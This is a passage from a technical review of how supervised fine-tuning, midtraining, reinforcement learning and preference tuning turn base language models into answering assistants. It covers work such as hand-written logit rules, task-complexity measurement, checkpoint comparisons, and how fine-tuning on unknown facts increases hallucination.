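| Titles with poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Dishes with recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Players' ratings with chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems mostly didn't write poems when the user wanted something else, but the narrow training left small traces. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its data does. The model trained on maths problems solved similar problems in the style of its training data. It also ended answers on quite different subjects with four hash signs and a number, which mark the result in that data. That marker always came just before the ending token in training, so the model may have learned it as part of how an answer ends.

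Chess was the exception, and almost every output was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because most games start with one of very few moves, which a model can learn to write regardless of the prompt. Chess is also the only one of the five datasets with no ordinary sentences or phrases in either its prompts or its answers. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

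### Three hand-written rules

If training on poems or maths can make a model answer, the necessary change may be quite simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing a change by hand. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, they multiplied the base model's probability by one from a small set of rules:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

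The term $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rules give each token a score $r(w, x)$, and the softmax turns the scores into $p_{\text{rules}}$. The result is the same as adding the scores to the base model's logits:

$$p_a(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}.$$

There are three rules:

- The ending token's score starts at zero and rises steadily with the length of the response, reaching 15 at 250 tokens.
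- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. List and heading markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1, while "I", "We", "What", "should" and pieces of the template's tags get between −3 and −6.
- Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

The ending rule depends only on how many tokens the model has generated, not on whether the answer is complete. It multiplies the ending token's probability, before rescaling, by about 20 after 50 tokens, 1,800 after 125 and more than three million after 250.

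The other rules suppress typical base-model behaviour. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the base model gave "What", the start of another question, a probability of 0.4 and "The" 0.3. A score of −3 for "What" alone would change these to about 0.03 and 0.48. The penalty on tokens already used discourages loops, much like the repetition penalty in the URIAL experiments. In the published code, it also covers the user's message, which makes the model less likely to repeat the question.

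With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on maths problems. It won 16.3% without the fixed scores, 14.3% without the penalty on used tokens and 10.4% without the ending rule. Removing the ending rule lowered the win rate most, by 14 of the 22 percentage points gained over the base model. The three losses add up to more than 22 points, so the rules work better together than separately.

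Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the scores by hand using a separate set of 56 instructions, so the rules contain some human knowledge of what good answers look like. The rules show that a simple change can be enough to make a base model answer, but not that SFT makes the same change.

With a win rate of 24.4%, the rule-based model still lost about three comparisons in four to a small model trained on 1,030 examples. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of its answers and considered only one, about the rules of kickball, really good. When asked how US states got their names, the model wrote about the country's size, population and first European settlers. The text was fluent and roughly on topic, but it didn't answer the question.

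Win rates don't measure how serious the losses are. A model that matched ordinary SFT on 87% of prompts and lost on the rest would win about 43%, and so would a model that was slightly worse on every prompt. Hewitt and colleagues use a 10% win rate as a rough sign that responses are reasonable. Passing that mark shows that a model has largely stopped continuing the user's text and started responding to it, but checking whether its answers are correct takes a different kind of test.

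### Hidden instruction data and reasoning that keeps improving

These results would be less surprising if the base models' pretraining data had included instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama 2, so they also tested OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. Ordinary web text still contains many questions with answers, so the experiments measure only how little further training a model needs when its pretraining data included such examples.

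Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object to the kind of evidence behind the hypothesis, which came mostly from chat prompts and judges' preferences. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts in sequence. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

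$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

with a different constant $b$ for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, $2^{1/b}$, with no plateau of the kind LIMA's ratings had shown.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew.

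A comparison with LIMA shows how misleading a model judge can be. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task. GPT-4o then chose between their responses, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
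|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got fewer than a third as many answers right as the other model. The high ratings for LIMA and URIAL are therefore good evidence of a helpful style but weak evidence of ability in subjects like mathematics.

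When more training raises a model's accuracy, the model may have learned to use abilities it already had, as FLAN largely did in translation, rather than to reason in new ways. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility.

They also tested whether SFT can add knowledge, using 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ends. They trained the model on a direct question about each event, then asked questions that combined the event with another fact, such as the name of a singer's father. Accuracy on the combined questions rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on questions of this type about older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%. SFT can evidently teach some new facts. But the hypothesis is that pretraining supplies "almost" all of a model's knowledge, which is too vague for a hundred facts to clearly contradict.

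### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its expected score over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

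$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where the weights don't count towards the length. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a language model available, it might need only a few instructions. The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

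In terms of program length, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. This definition covers evidence from small datasets, small weight changes and prompts, since each is a way to write a short program.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained adapter weights, and others contained training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them.

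The researchers compressed text using the model's own predictions. A token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the compressed size of a text is its next-token loss, summed over the tokens and converted to bits. A 300-token answer with an average loss of 1.4 nats per token would take about 606 bits, or 76 bytes. Text that the model already predicts well adds little to the compressed size.

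The programs were very short. On GSM8K, the untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, more than half of it Python code, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in the ImageNet collection) raised it to 78.4%. On IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that software can check, all three models tested reached their best results with programs of little more than 1.25 megabytes.

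Pretraining had already made good performance possible, and full post-training made the programs needed to reach it even shorter. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best result on GSM8K, while its post-trained version gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, though, which could explain part of the effect.

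This reformulation addresses the complaint that the hypothesis is too vague to test. It is also consistent with the steady improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because the complexity depends on the level of performance required. A few hundred bytes can be enough to reach 72% but far too little to reach 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't improve much on 78.4% even with their largest programs, and they suggest that going further may take considerably more information. Their results therefore don't weaken the evidence on reasoning, but they do undermine the inference that if more data improves a model's performance, the model must have lacked the ability.

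They also reply to Chen and colleagues (2025), who counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the network's output layer could bring it out. Chen and colleagues found that this retraining was not enough for mathematics. But it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did, so its failure is weak evidence of how much information the model needed.

The main experiments only partly answer the objection about hidden instruction data. They used models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining, but the text from that stage may still have contained some instruction data.

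The new definition doesn't set a limit on how long a "short" program can be, or how high performance must be. It also doesn't count the work of finding the program. The researchers could train an adapter on up to 395,000 mathematics problems and count only the adapter's size. A developer with a thousand examples might never find a program that short, even though one exists.

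## Whether the change can come before supervised fine-tuning or without it

An earlier stage of training could make a change this small before SFT begins. Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as SFT, so dialogues in its data also raise the probability of answers and end-of-turn tokens. Researchers can check for this by comparing copies of one model saved after successive stages. They can also skip SFT and see what other training achieves.

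### The ending token in K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon 7B is an open model from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. According to *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, a download page for the model, the institute released intermediate copies so that people could study how capabilities change during training. Yang and colleagues had found that base and chat models favour different ending tokens in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. They then used four of the K2-Horizon copies, taken at the end of pretraining, of a midtraining stage, of an SFT stage and of the whole process.

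All four copies have both endoftext and im_end in their stop set, so any difference in how they end a response comes from their weights. The pretrained copy mainly gives endoftext the higher probability, while the final model gives im_end the higher probability. Most of the shift happens during midtraining. The midtrained copy already gives im_end a substantial probability, and the SFT copy's balance between the two tokens is close to the final model's. Yang and colleagues plot these probabilities without printing the values, so the curves are better evidence for the order of the changes than for their exact size.

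In this model, then, another stage did more than SFT to establish the end-of-turn token. SFT may have done even less than the comparison suggests, because later midtraining could account for some of the remaining shift. IFM's page refers to several midtraining stages, and the name of the midtrained copy suggests that it comes from the end of the first.

The likely cause is that midtraining included dialogues with im_end after the answers. IFM has published the training data, so counting that token in each stage's data could test this. The pretrained copy gives im_end a small but non-negligible probability, whereas Qwen3 1.7B Base gives it $10^{-11}$, so some dialogues may have entered even earlier. That would fit IFM's practice with an earlier model, for which the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes adding reasoning and tool use throughout training and then applying "simple supervised fine-tuning".

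The measurement covers only whether a model prefers endoftext or im_end at the end of a response to a mathematics problem. A model with either preference could answer questions well or badly.

### Pretraining on instructions and answers

Developers could go further and put instructions and answers into pretraining from the start. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, trained models from scratch only on such pairs. They collected millions of real requests from chat logs, forums and search engines, and replaced specific details with blanks to make about 18 million templates. Software then matched web documents to templates, filled in the blanks and took an answer from the document. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the source, and a judge model removed weak pairs.

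The resulting text has the word "Instruction" before each request and "Answer" before each response. Patel and colleagues compared this method with other ways of preparing the same web documents by training models of 1.8 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens. The table shows the results for about 300 billion tokens. MixEval tests mostly knowledge, and MT-Bench-101 scores responses to open-ended requests out of 10. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model on AlpacaEval.

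| Pretraining data | MixEval accuracy | MT-Bench-101 score | Win rate of FineInstructions model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

The FineInstructions model had the best score on every measure. When trained on a smaller collection of 23 billion tokens, it reached 31.7% accuracy on MixEval, compared with 17.8% for the model trained on the original documents. Cleaner text could explain part of the improvement, since the procedure leaves out page headers, footers and other noise. But rephrasing the documents also cleans them without improving MixEval accuracy.

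Questions and answers alone were not enough to produce this improvement. The synthetic questions in the third row often make sense only beside their source document, such as which club a person named Helen likes. The model trained on them did better on MixEval than the one trained on the original documents, but it lost to the FineInstructions model more often on open-ended requests. OpenAI similarly found, when comparing InstructGPT's SFT data with FLAN and T0, that academic tasks prepared a model poorly for what users ask.

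The model trained on original documents could also answer. Patel and colleagues tested it with the same "Instruction" and "Answer" labels, read the responses, and found that all the models answered in a reasonable format with few breakdowns. The scores in the table therefore mostly measure answer quality and are weak evidence about what makes a model answer at all.

The experiment also doesn't fully remove SFT from the process. Instruction-tuned Llama models wrote the examples the team used to build its data-making software, and smaller tuned Llama models filled in the templates. The main comparison doesn't include a model that went through ordinary pretraining and then SFT, so it can't show whether instruction data works better early or late.

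As a side effect, pretraining on these pairs made the model consistently write long answers and give short ones a low probability, so Patel and colleagues avoided benchmarks that compare the probabilities of brief answer choices. A model can evidently learn the usual length of an answer in pretraining as well as in SFT.

### Base models with and without a template

Developers rarely say how much instruction data a base model has seen, but its behaviour can give a clue. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics problems. They first used each problem alone as the prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the model answered it or continued the text. They then repeated the test with two templates, one describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons before it answers, and the other using Qwen's chat format with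 a request to work step by step.

The Qwen2.5 models answered every problem without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with a template, and one that described a conversation worked best. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the smallest share of problems without a template, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a nearly pure base model.

A template could even make Qwen models less accurate. This table gives the average accuracy of two mathematics models on five benchmarks when they always output the most probable token.

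| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the conversation template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Problem after four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Problem in Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Problem alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

GPT-3 did much better with worked examples than without them, whereas these models did best with the problem alone. Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation. Qwen's developers used question-and-answer data from their chat models in pretraining, and may have simply joined each question $q$ to its answer $o$. The log-probability of the joined text is

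$$\log p(q, o) = \log p(q) + \log p(o \mid q).$$

SFT trains the last term when prompts are masked, and the sum when the loss counts prompts too. A model pretrained on such text has therefore already had training very close to SFT, but without chat markers. Adding four solved examples or an unfamiliar template would make the prompt less like the model's training data.

This remains a hypothesis about Qwen's data. The test used only mathematics problems, and the judge did not assess quality or whether the response ended in the right place. The 100% answering rate shows that these models start answering mathematics problems. They might still continue an everyday question with more questions, or keep writing after a correct solution.

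One experiment seems to conflict with these results. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report that Qwen3 1.7B Base produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format. They had to use plain text that asked the model to answer the following question. Yet Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 50.6% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark with Qwen's chat template.

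Both results make sense if the two models saw different data. Training on examples with chat markers would teach a model what to do after them. A model trained without a marker has had no practice with it as input, and the template puts several such tokens around a question the model could otherwise handle. Yang and colleagues measured the $10^{-11}$ for im_end in this same Qwen3 model, so its pretraining data probably contained few chat markers or none. A model like this may answer plain questions well and still fail when they are in the chat format.

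But other differences could contribute. The models differ in size and generation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also sampled at a temperature of 0.9, where base models tend to do worse, while Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token. Running both models on the same questions with the same settings would help separate these explanations.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the chat format is a product of post-training rather than a property of the underlying weights. That is reasonable for the model they tested but too broad as a general rule, because K2-Horizon gave an end-of-turn token a noticeable probability before midtraining.

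### Distillation from a pretrained model

Comparing checkpoints can't show whether a model needs SFT, because every later K2-Horizon checkpoint went through it. Yang and colleagues' distillation runs are more direct evidence, in which the final K2-Horizon model was the teacher and the students had no written answers to imitate.

The student that started from the pretrained copy moved from endoftext to im_end, so it learned the end-of-turn token without SFT. The Qwen3 student in the earlier experiment never did. The difference can be explained by how often each student tried the token. If $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ and $A_k$ is the token's score, the expected push on the logit of im_end at one position is

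$$p_{\text{im\_end}}\left(A_{\text{im\_end}} - \sum_k p_k A_k\right).$$

In the earlier example, the teacher assigns probability 0.95 to im_end and 0.01 to endoftext, and the student assigns 0.8 to endoftext. If the student's probability for im_end is 0.01, the push is about 0.08. If it is $10^{-11}$, the push is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, nearly 300 million times weaker, even though the token's score is much higher. In SFT, the push would be almost 1 in both cases. In practice, therefore, a model can learn an ending without SFT only if it already sometimes produces that ending.

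Later in the run, though, the K2-Horizon student lost what it had learned. Its probabilities for both ending tokens fell towards zero, and almost every response reached the length limit. The same happened when the researchers pooled the two tokens, so disagreement about which token to use can't be the whole cause. Students that started from the midtrained and SFT copies didn't collapse, but their runs lasted 200 steps, against 400 for the pretrained student, so it's unknown whether they would have collapsed later.

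Yang and colleagues point out that this kind of training gives less encouragement to stop than it should. When a student continues, it may go on to write many tokens that the teacher finds improbable. Those later tokens get low scores, but the decision to continue does not. If the loss took the whole rest of the response into account, the ending token's logit would receive an additional push of

$$p_{\text{stop}} \times C,$$

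where $p_{\text{stop}}$ is the student's probability of stopping and $C$ is the disagreement with the teacher that it can expect if it may go on. With $p_{\text{stop}} = 0.3$ and $C = 2$, for instance, training leaves out a push of 0.6. The missing push shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher, so it explains long responses early in training better than a collapse near the end. The researchers leave the cause of the collapse open.

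### Reinforcement learning without SFT

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model to have skipped SFT. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes, DeepSeek applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The system prompt specified a format for the model's reasoning, and the rewards depended on the correctness of the answer and adherence to that format. Performance and response length both increased during training.

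R1-Zero became very good at reasoning problems without imitating any written dialogues after pretraining. But its developers still had to get the base model to attempt an answer. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base often failed to answer without a template, and R1-Zero's template describes a user asking a question and an assistant solving it. The prompt provides the format that SFT would otherwise teach, much as URIAL's example answers do.

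RL needs this help because it can only reward responses that the model writes. The method used for R1-Zero, GRPO, draws a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

If every response in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that answers correctly 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it usually continues the question with another question and succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the chance is below 1%. A template that makes the model answer can therefore determine whether RL has any correct responses to reinforce.

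The choice of template also affects how large the gain from RL looks. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with each of the three prompts and, with suitable training questions, reached an average accuracy of about 40% every time. Compared with the scores in the table above, that is a gain of about 32 percentage points with the conversation template, 16 with the chat template and 7 with the problem alone. Most of the 32-point gain came from recovering an ability that the conversation template had suppressed.

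Claims that RL produces self-correction need the same caution. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha!" in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), another study of RL without SFT, uses GPT-4o to look for behaviours such as backtracking and checking intermediate results as training proceeds. Such counts must be compared with the base model's rate to show what RL adds.

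Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero are weaker evidence that RL can replace SFT because they started from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining may have included questions joined to their answers. If so, those experiments skipped the SFT stage but kept much of its data. An experiment with Llama 3.2 3B suggests that such data matters. Liu and colleagues found that RL on the original base model improved its mathematics only slightly. The gains were much larger when they first continued its pretraining on mathematical text, which in one version included questions joined to their solutions.

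They trained on the joined pairs for two passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the peak rate that OLMo 2's developers used for SFT. This "continued pretraining" is hard to distinguish from SFT, except that the loss includes the questions and the text has no chat markers.

#### Length and readability

Rewarding correct answers does not alone teach a model to stop. In their own runs, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A response that rambled on after the answer could still earn the full reward, as long as the checker found the answer.

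GRPO is also biased towards long wrong answers, because it divides each response's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong responses both have $A = -1$, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. The update pushes down each token of the short response, including the one that ends it, with a weight of 0.01, and each token of the long response with a weight of 0.001. Removing this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, made wrong responses considerably shorter without lowering accuracy. Some of the growth in length that people had taken for deeper reasoning may have come from this formula.

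DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero's responses could be hard to follow and mixed languages. When the company trained R1, it put a small SFT stage before RL. A reward for the right answer and the right tags does not depend on whether a person can read the reasoning in between, while SFT trains the model on readable text from the start.

### Preference tuning without SFT

Applying DPO directly to a base model has a different weakness. DPO raises the probability of a preferred response $y_w$ relative to a rejected response $y_l$, so each update follows

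$$\nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x),$$

multiplied by a positive factor. Usually both responses are complete answers that end with the same end-of-turn token. The preferred response then pushes that token's logit up at its last position, and the rejected one pushes it down at its own. If the base model gives the token a probability near zero in both places, the two pushes have almost equal strength. They largely cancel to the extent that the network treats the two endings alike.

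The same argument applies to anything else the two responses have in common, including that both answer the question. DPO data shows which of two answers is better, but it contains no example of a model continuing with another question unless someone includes one as a rejected response. Adding the SFT loss on the preferred response would restore the missing signal, but the method would then include SFT. These are predictions from the formula, and one could test them by applying DPO to a base model and counting how often it answers and stops.

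### What "base model" can still mean

The name "base model" now mainly means that a model hasn't been through the stages its developer calls post-training. A user can't tell from the name whether the model was trained on questions with answers, or on dialogues with chat markers. DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen2.5-Math and the pretrained K2-Horizon are all base models, but they respond to a bare question or end a response in quite different ways.

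Showing that SFT caused a change requires comparing it with other training from the same starting point. A researcher could take a checkpoint with known pretraining data and train one copy on dialogues and another on ordinary documents, with the same number of tokens and learning rate. A third copy could be trained on the dialogues mixed into ordinary pretraining text. If the third copy changed as much as the first, the dialogues would be responsible and the separate stage would not matter.

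The test also needs to control for prompt format. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the word "philosophy" in 34% of the tuned Qwen3 model's responses to introspective questions, but in fewer than 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that the difference could come from the training, the format or both, because the tuned model received chat-formatted prompts and the base model received plain ones. Giving the tuned model the plain prompts too would show how much of the difference remains when the format is the same.

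K2-Horizon would be a good model for such an experiment because its data and intermediate copies are public. A researcher could skip midtraining and run SFT directly on the pretrained copy. If the model then moved to im_end just as fully, midtraining would have caused most of that move in the original model only because it came first.

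## The writer's knowledge and reasons, which the loss does not see

Dialogues can enter training at several stages, and at each one the next-token loss has no term for whether a written answer is true, whether the model already had the information in it, or why the writer chose it. If one contractor knows that the capital of France is Paris and another guesses it, the model gets the same target from both.

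### Answers the model could not have known

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate, that is, to state false things fluently. The Decoder reports his two examples. When a model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" to a question about the genre of Star Wars, and it already learned this fact in pretraining, it learns to answer from what it has learned. When it is trained to answer "Solo" to a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off, and it never saw this fact in pretraining, it learns to answer without having the information.

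Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes the two possible results of training a model on a fact it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, and learn to answer questions without knowing the answers.

The gradient shows why the loss can't prevent this. The table uses invented probabilities for the Han Solo question and treats each answer as one token.

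| Does the model have the fact? | Written answer | Probability before the update | Slope for its logit | What the model may learn for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Solo" | 0.9 | −0.1 | to state what it knows |
| No | "Solo" | 0.001 | −0.999 | to guess |
| Yes | "I don't know" | 0.01 | −0.99 | to withhold what it knows |
| No | "I don't know" | 0.01 | −0.99 | to admit ignorance |

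The update raises the written answer's logit in every row, and it raises the logit for "Solo" about ten times as much when the model lacks the fact. Only the last row teaches the model to admit ignorance when it lacks the fact. A contractor can't choose that row on purpose, because they can't see which facts the model has.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument two years earlier. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), he considers a model that imitates someone who knows more than it does. Let $h$ be the information that only the writer has. The best possible imitation averages over it:

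$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_h P(a \mid q, h)\,P(h \mid q).$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random and then answering as confidently as a writer who had observed it. Suppose the writers know the answers to 95% of questions and the model knows 60%, all of which the writers also know. Of every 40 questions the model can't answer, the writers would answer 35 and write "I don't know" for 5. If the model can't tell which 5, it minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 12.5% on such questions and spreading the remaining probability over confident answers.

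Developers often train one model on another's answers. Goldberg points out that this can create the opposite mismatch, in which the student learns to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the teacher could not answer them.

A reader of Goldberg's post objected that, in the InstructGPT study, the SFT model hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the versions trained with RL. But that study measured hallucination on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarization, where the model doesn't need to recall facts. Goldberg's argument covers only questions that the model has to answer from memory. Another reader objected that updating all the weights would teach the model the missing fact. That objection is harder to dismiss, and answering it requires an experiment.

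### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first measured what a model knew and then trained it on facts it didn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?". For each question they tried ten prompts with different solved examples. With each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

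- *highly known* (24%): the most probable answer was correct with every prompt;
- *maybe known* (23%): it was correct with some prompts;
- *weakly known* (17%): only sampled answers were ever correct;
- *unknown* (36%): no answer was correct.

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which time it had learned every example. They also recorded its performance at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

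The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, the unknown examples did considerable harm.

A simple regression described the pattern well. With $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ as the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, out of $|D|$ in the dataset, accuracy on new questions was about

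$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

When the model had learned unknown facts amounting to another tenth of the dataset, its accuracy was about 0.8 points lower. The regression alone can't separate the effect of unknown facts from that of long training, because the model learns those facts late. But when the researchers removed the unknown facts, 50 passes of training lowered accuracy very little, so long training alone doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven types of fact that were absent from the training data.

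The clearest results come from training sets that each contained only one group of facts. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on those about highly known facts.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best stopping point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
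| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After fully learning a set of unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. In answer to the second reader's objection, SFT did add the new facts, but the model became less reliable about facts it already had.

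SFT can therefore add knowledge, but slowly and with some risk. It adds only the facts in its data, since even the model trained on unknown facts answered just 3.2% of test questions about other unknown facts. SFT was more useful for improving recall. Training on maybe-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT teaches more than style or format.

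#### Training a model to admit ignorance

The same study tested the case in the last row of the earlier table. In a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the researchers replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". They report how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were correct, and the shares below are calculated from those counts.

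| Training answer for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the change removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones per hundred questions. The model had learned to abstain on new questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have answered wrongly, so something in its activations must indicate whether it knows an answer.

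The result shows that SFT taught the model a good deal about when to abstain, so Goldberg's claim that RL is necessary for questions of this type is too strong. Schulman made a weaker claim, that SFT could teach a model how to express uncertainty but RL would have to teach it when to do so. The training needs information about what the model knows. RL gets this information by scoring answers that the model writes, and Gekhman and colleagues got it from 170 trial answers per question. Their labels fit only the model they tested, so another model trained on the same data would learn to abstain on some questions it could answer.

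Kang and colleagues (2024) support Schulman's argument more directly. As *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their work, a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those answers were confident statements, the model guesses confidently.

### Guessing or overwriting

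Schulman's argument is about questions a model can't answer, but the largest declines in the PaLM experiment were on questions the model could answer. A habit of guessing might explain these declines if the model had started to ignore what it knew. Alternatively, learning new facts might have damaged its knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

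They first reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed around 96%.

They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior information about either kind of place, so a general habit of guessing should develop equally from both. In two further sets, they replaced one or two tokens of each name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Its similarity measure equals 1 when two activation patterns point in the same direction.

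| Invented name | Average similarity to real city names | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the fall was 39 points for recombined names and at most 4 points for random identifiers. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases. These results are also evidence against a general shortage of storage as the cause, since a million identifiers would have taken up space too.

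Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network's knowledge as a memory that links each subject to an answer. Let $k_j$ be the model's internal pattern for a new subject and $k_h$ its pattern for a known one. If training links the new subject to answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for the known subject changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u \rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

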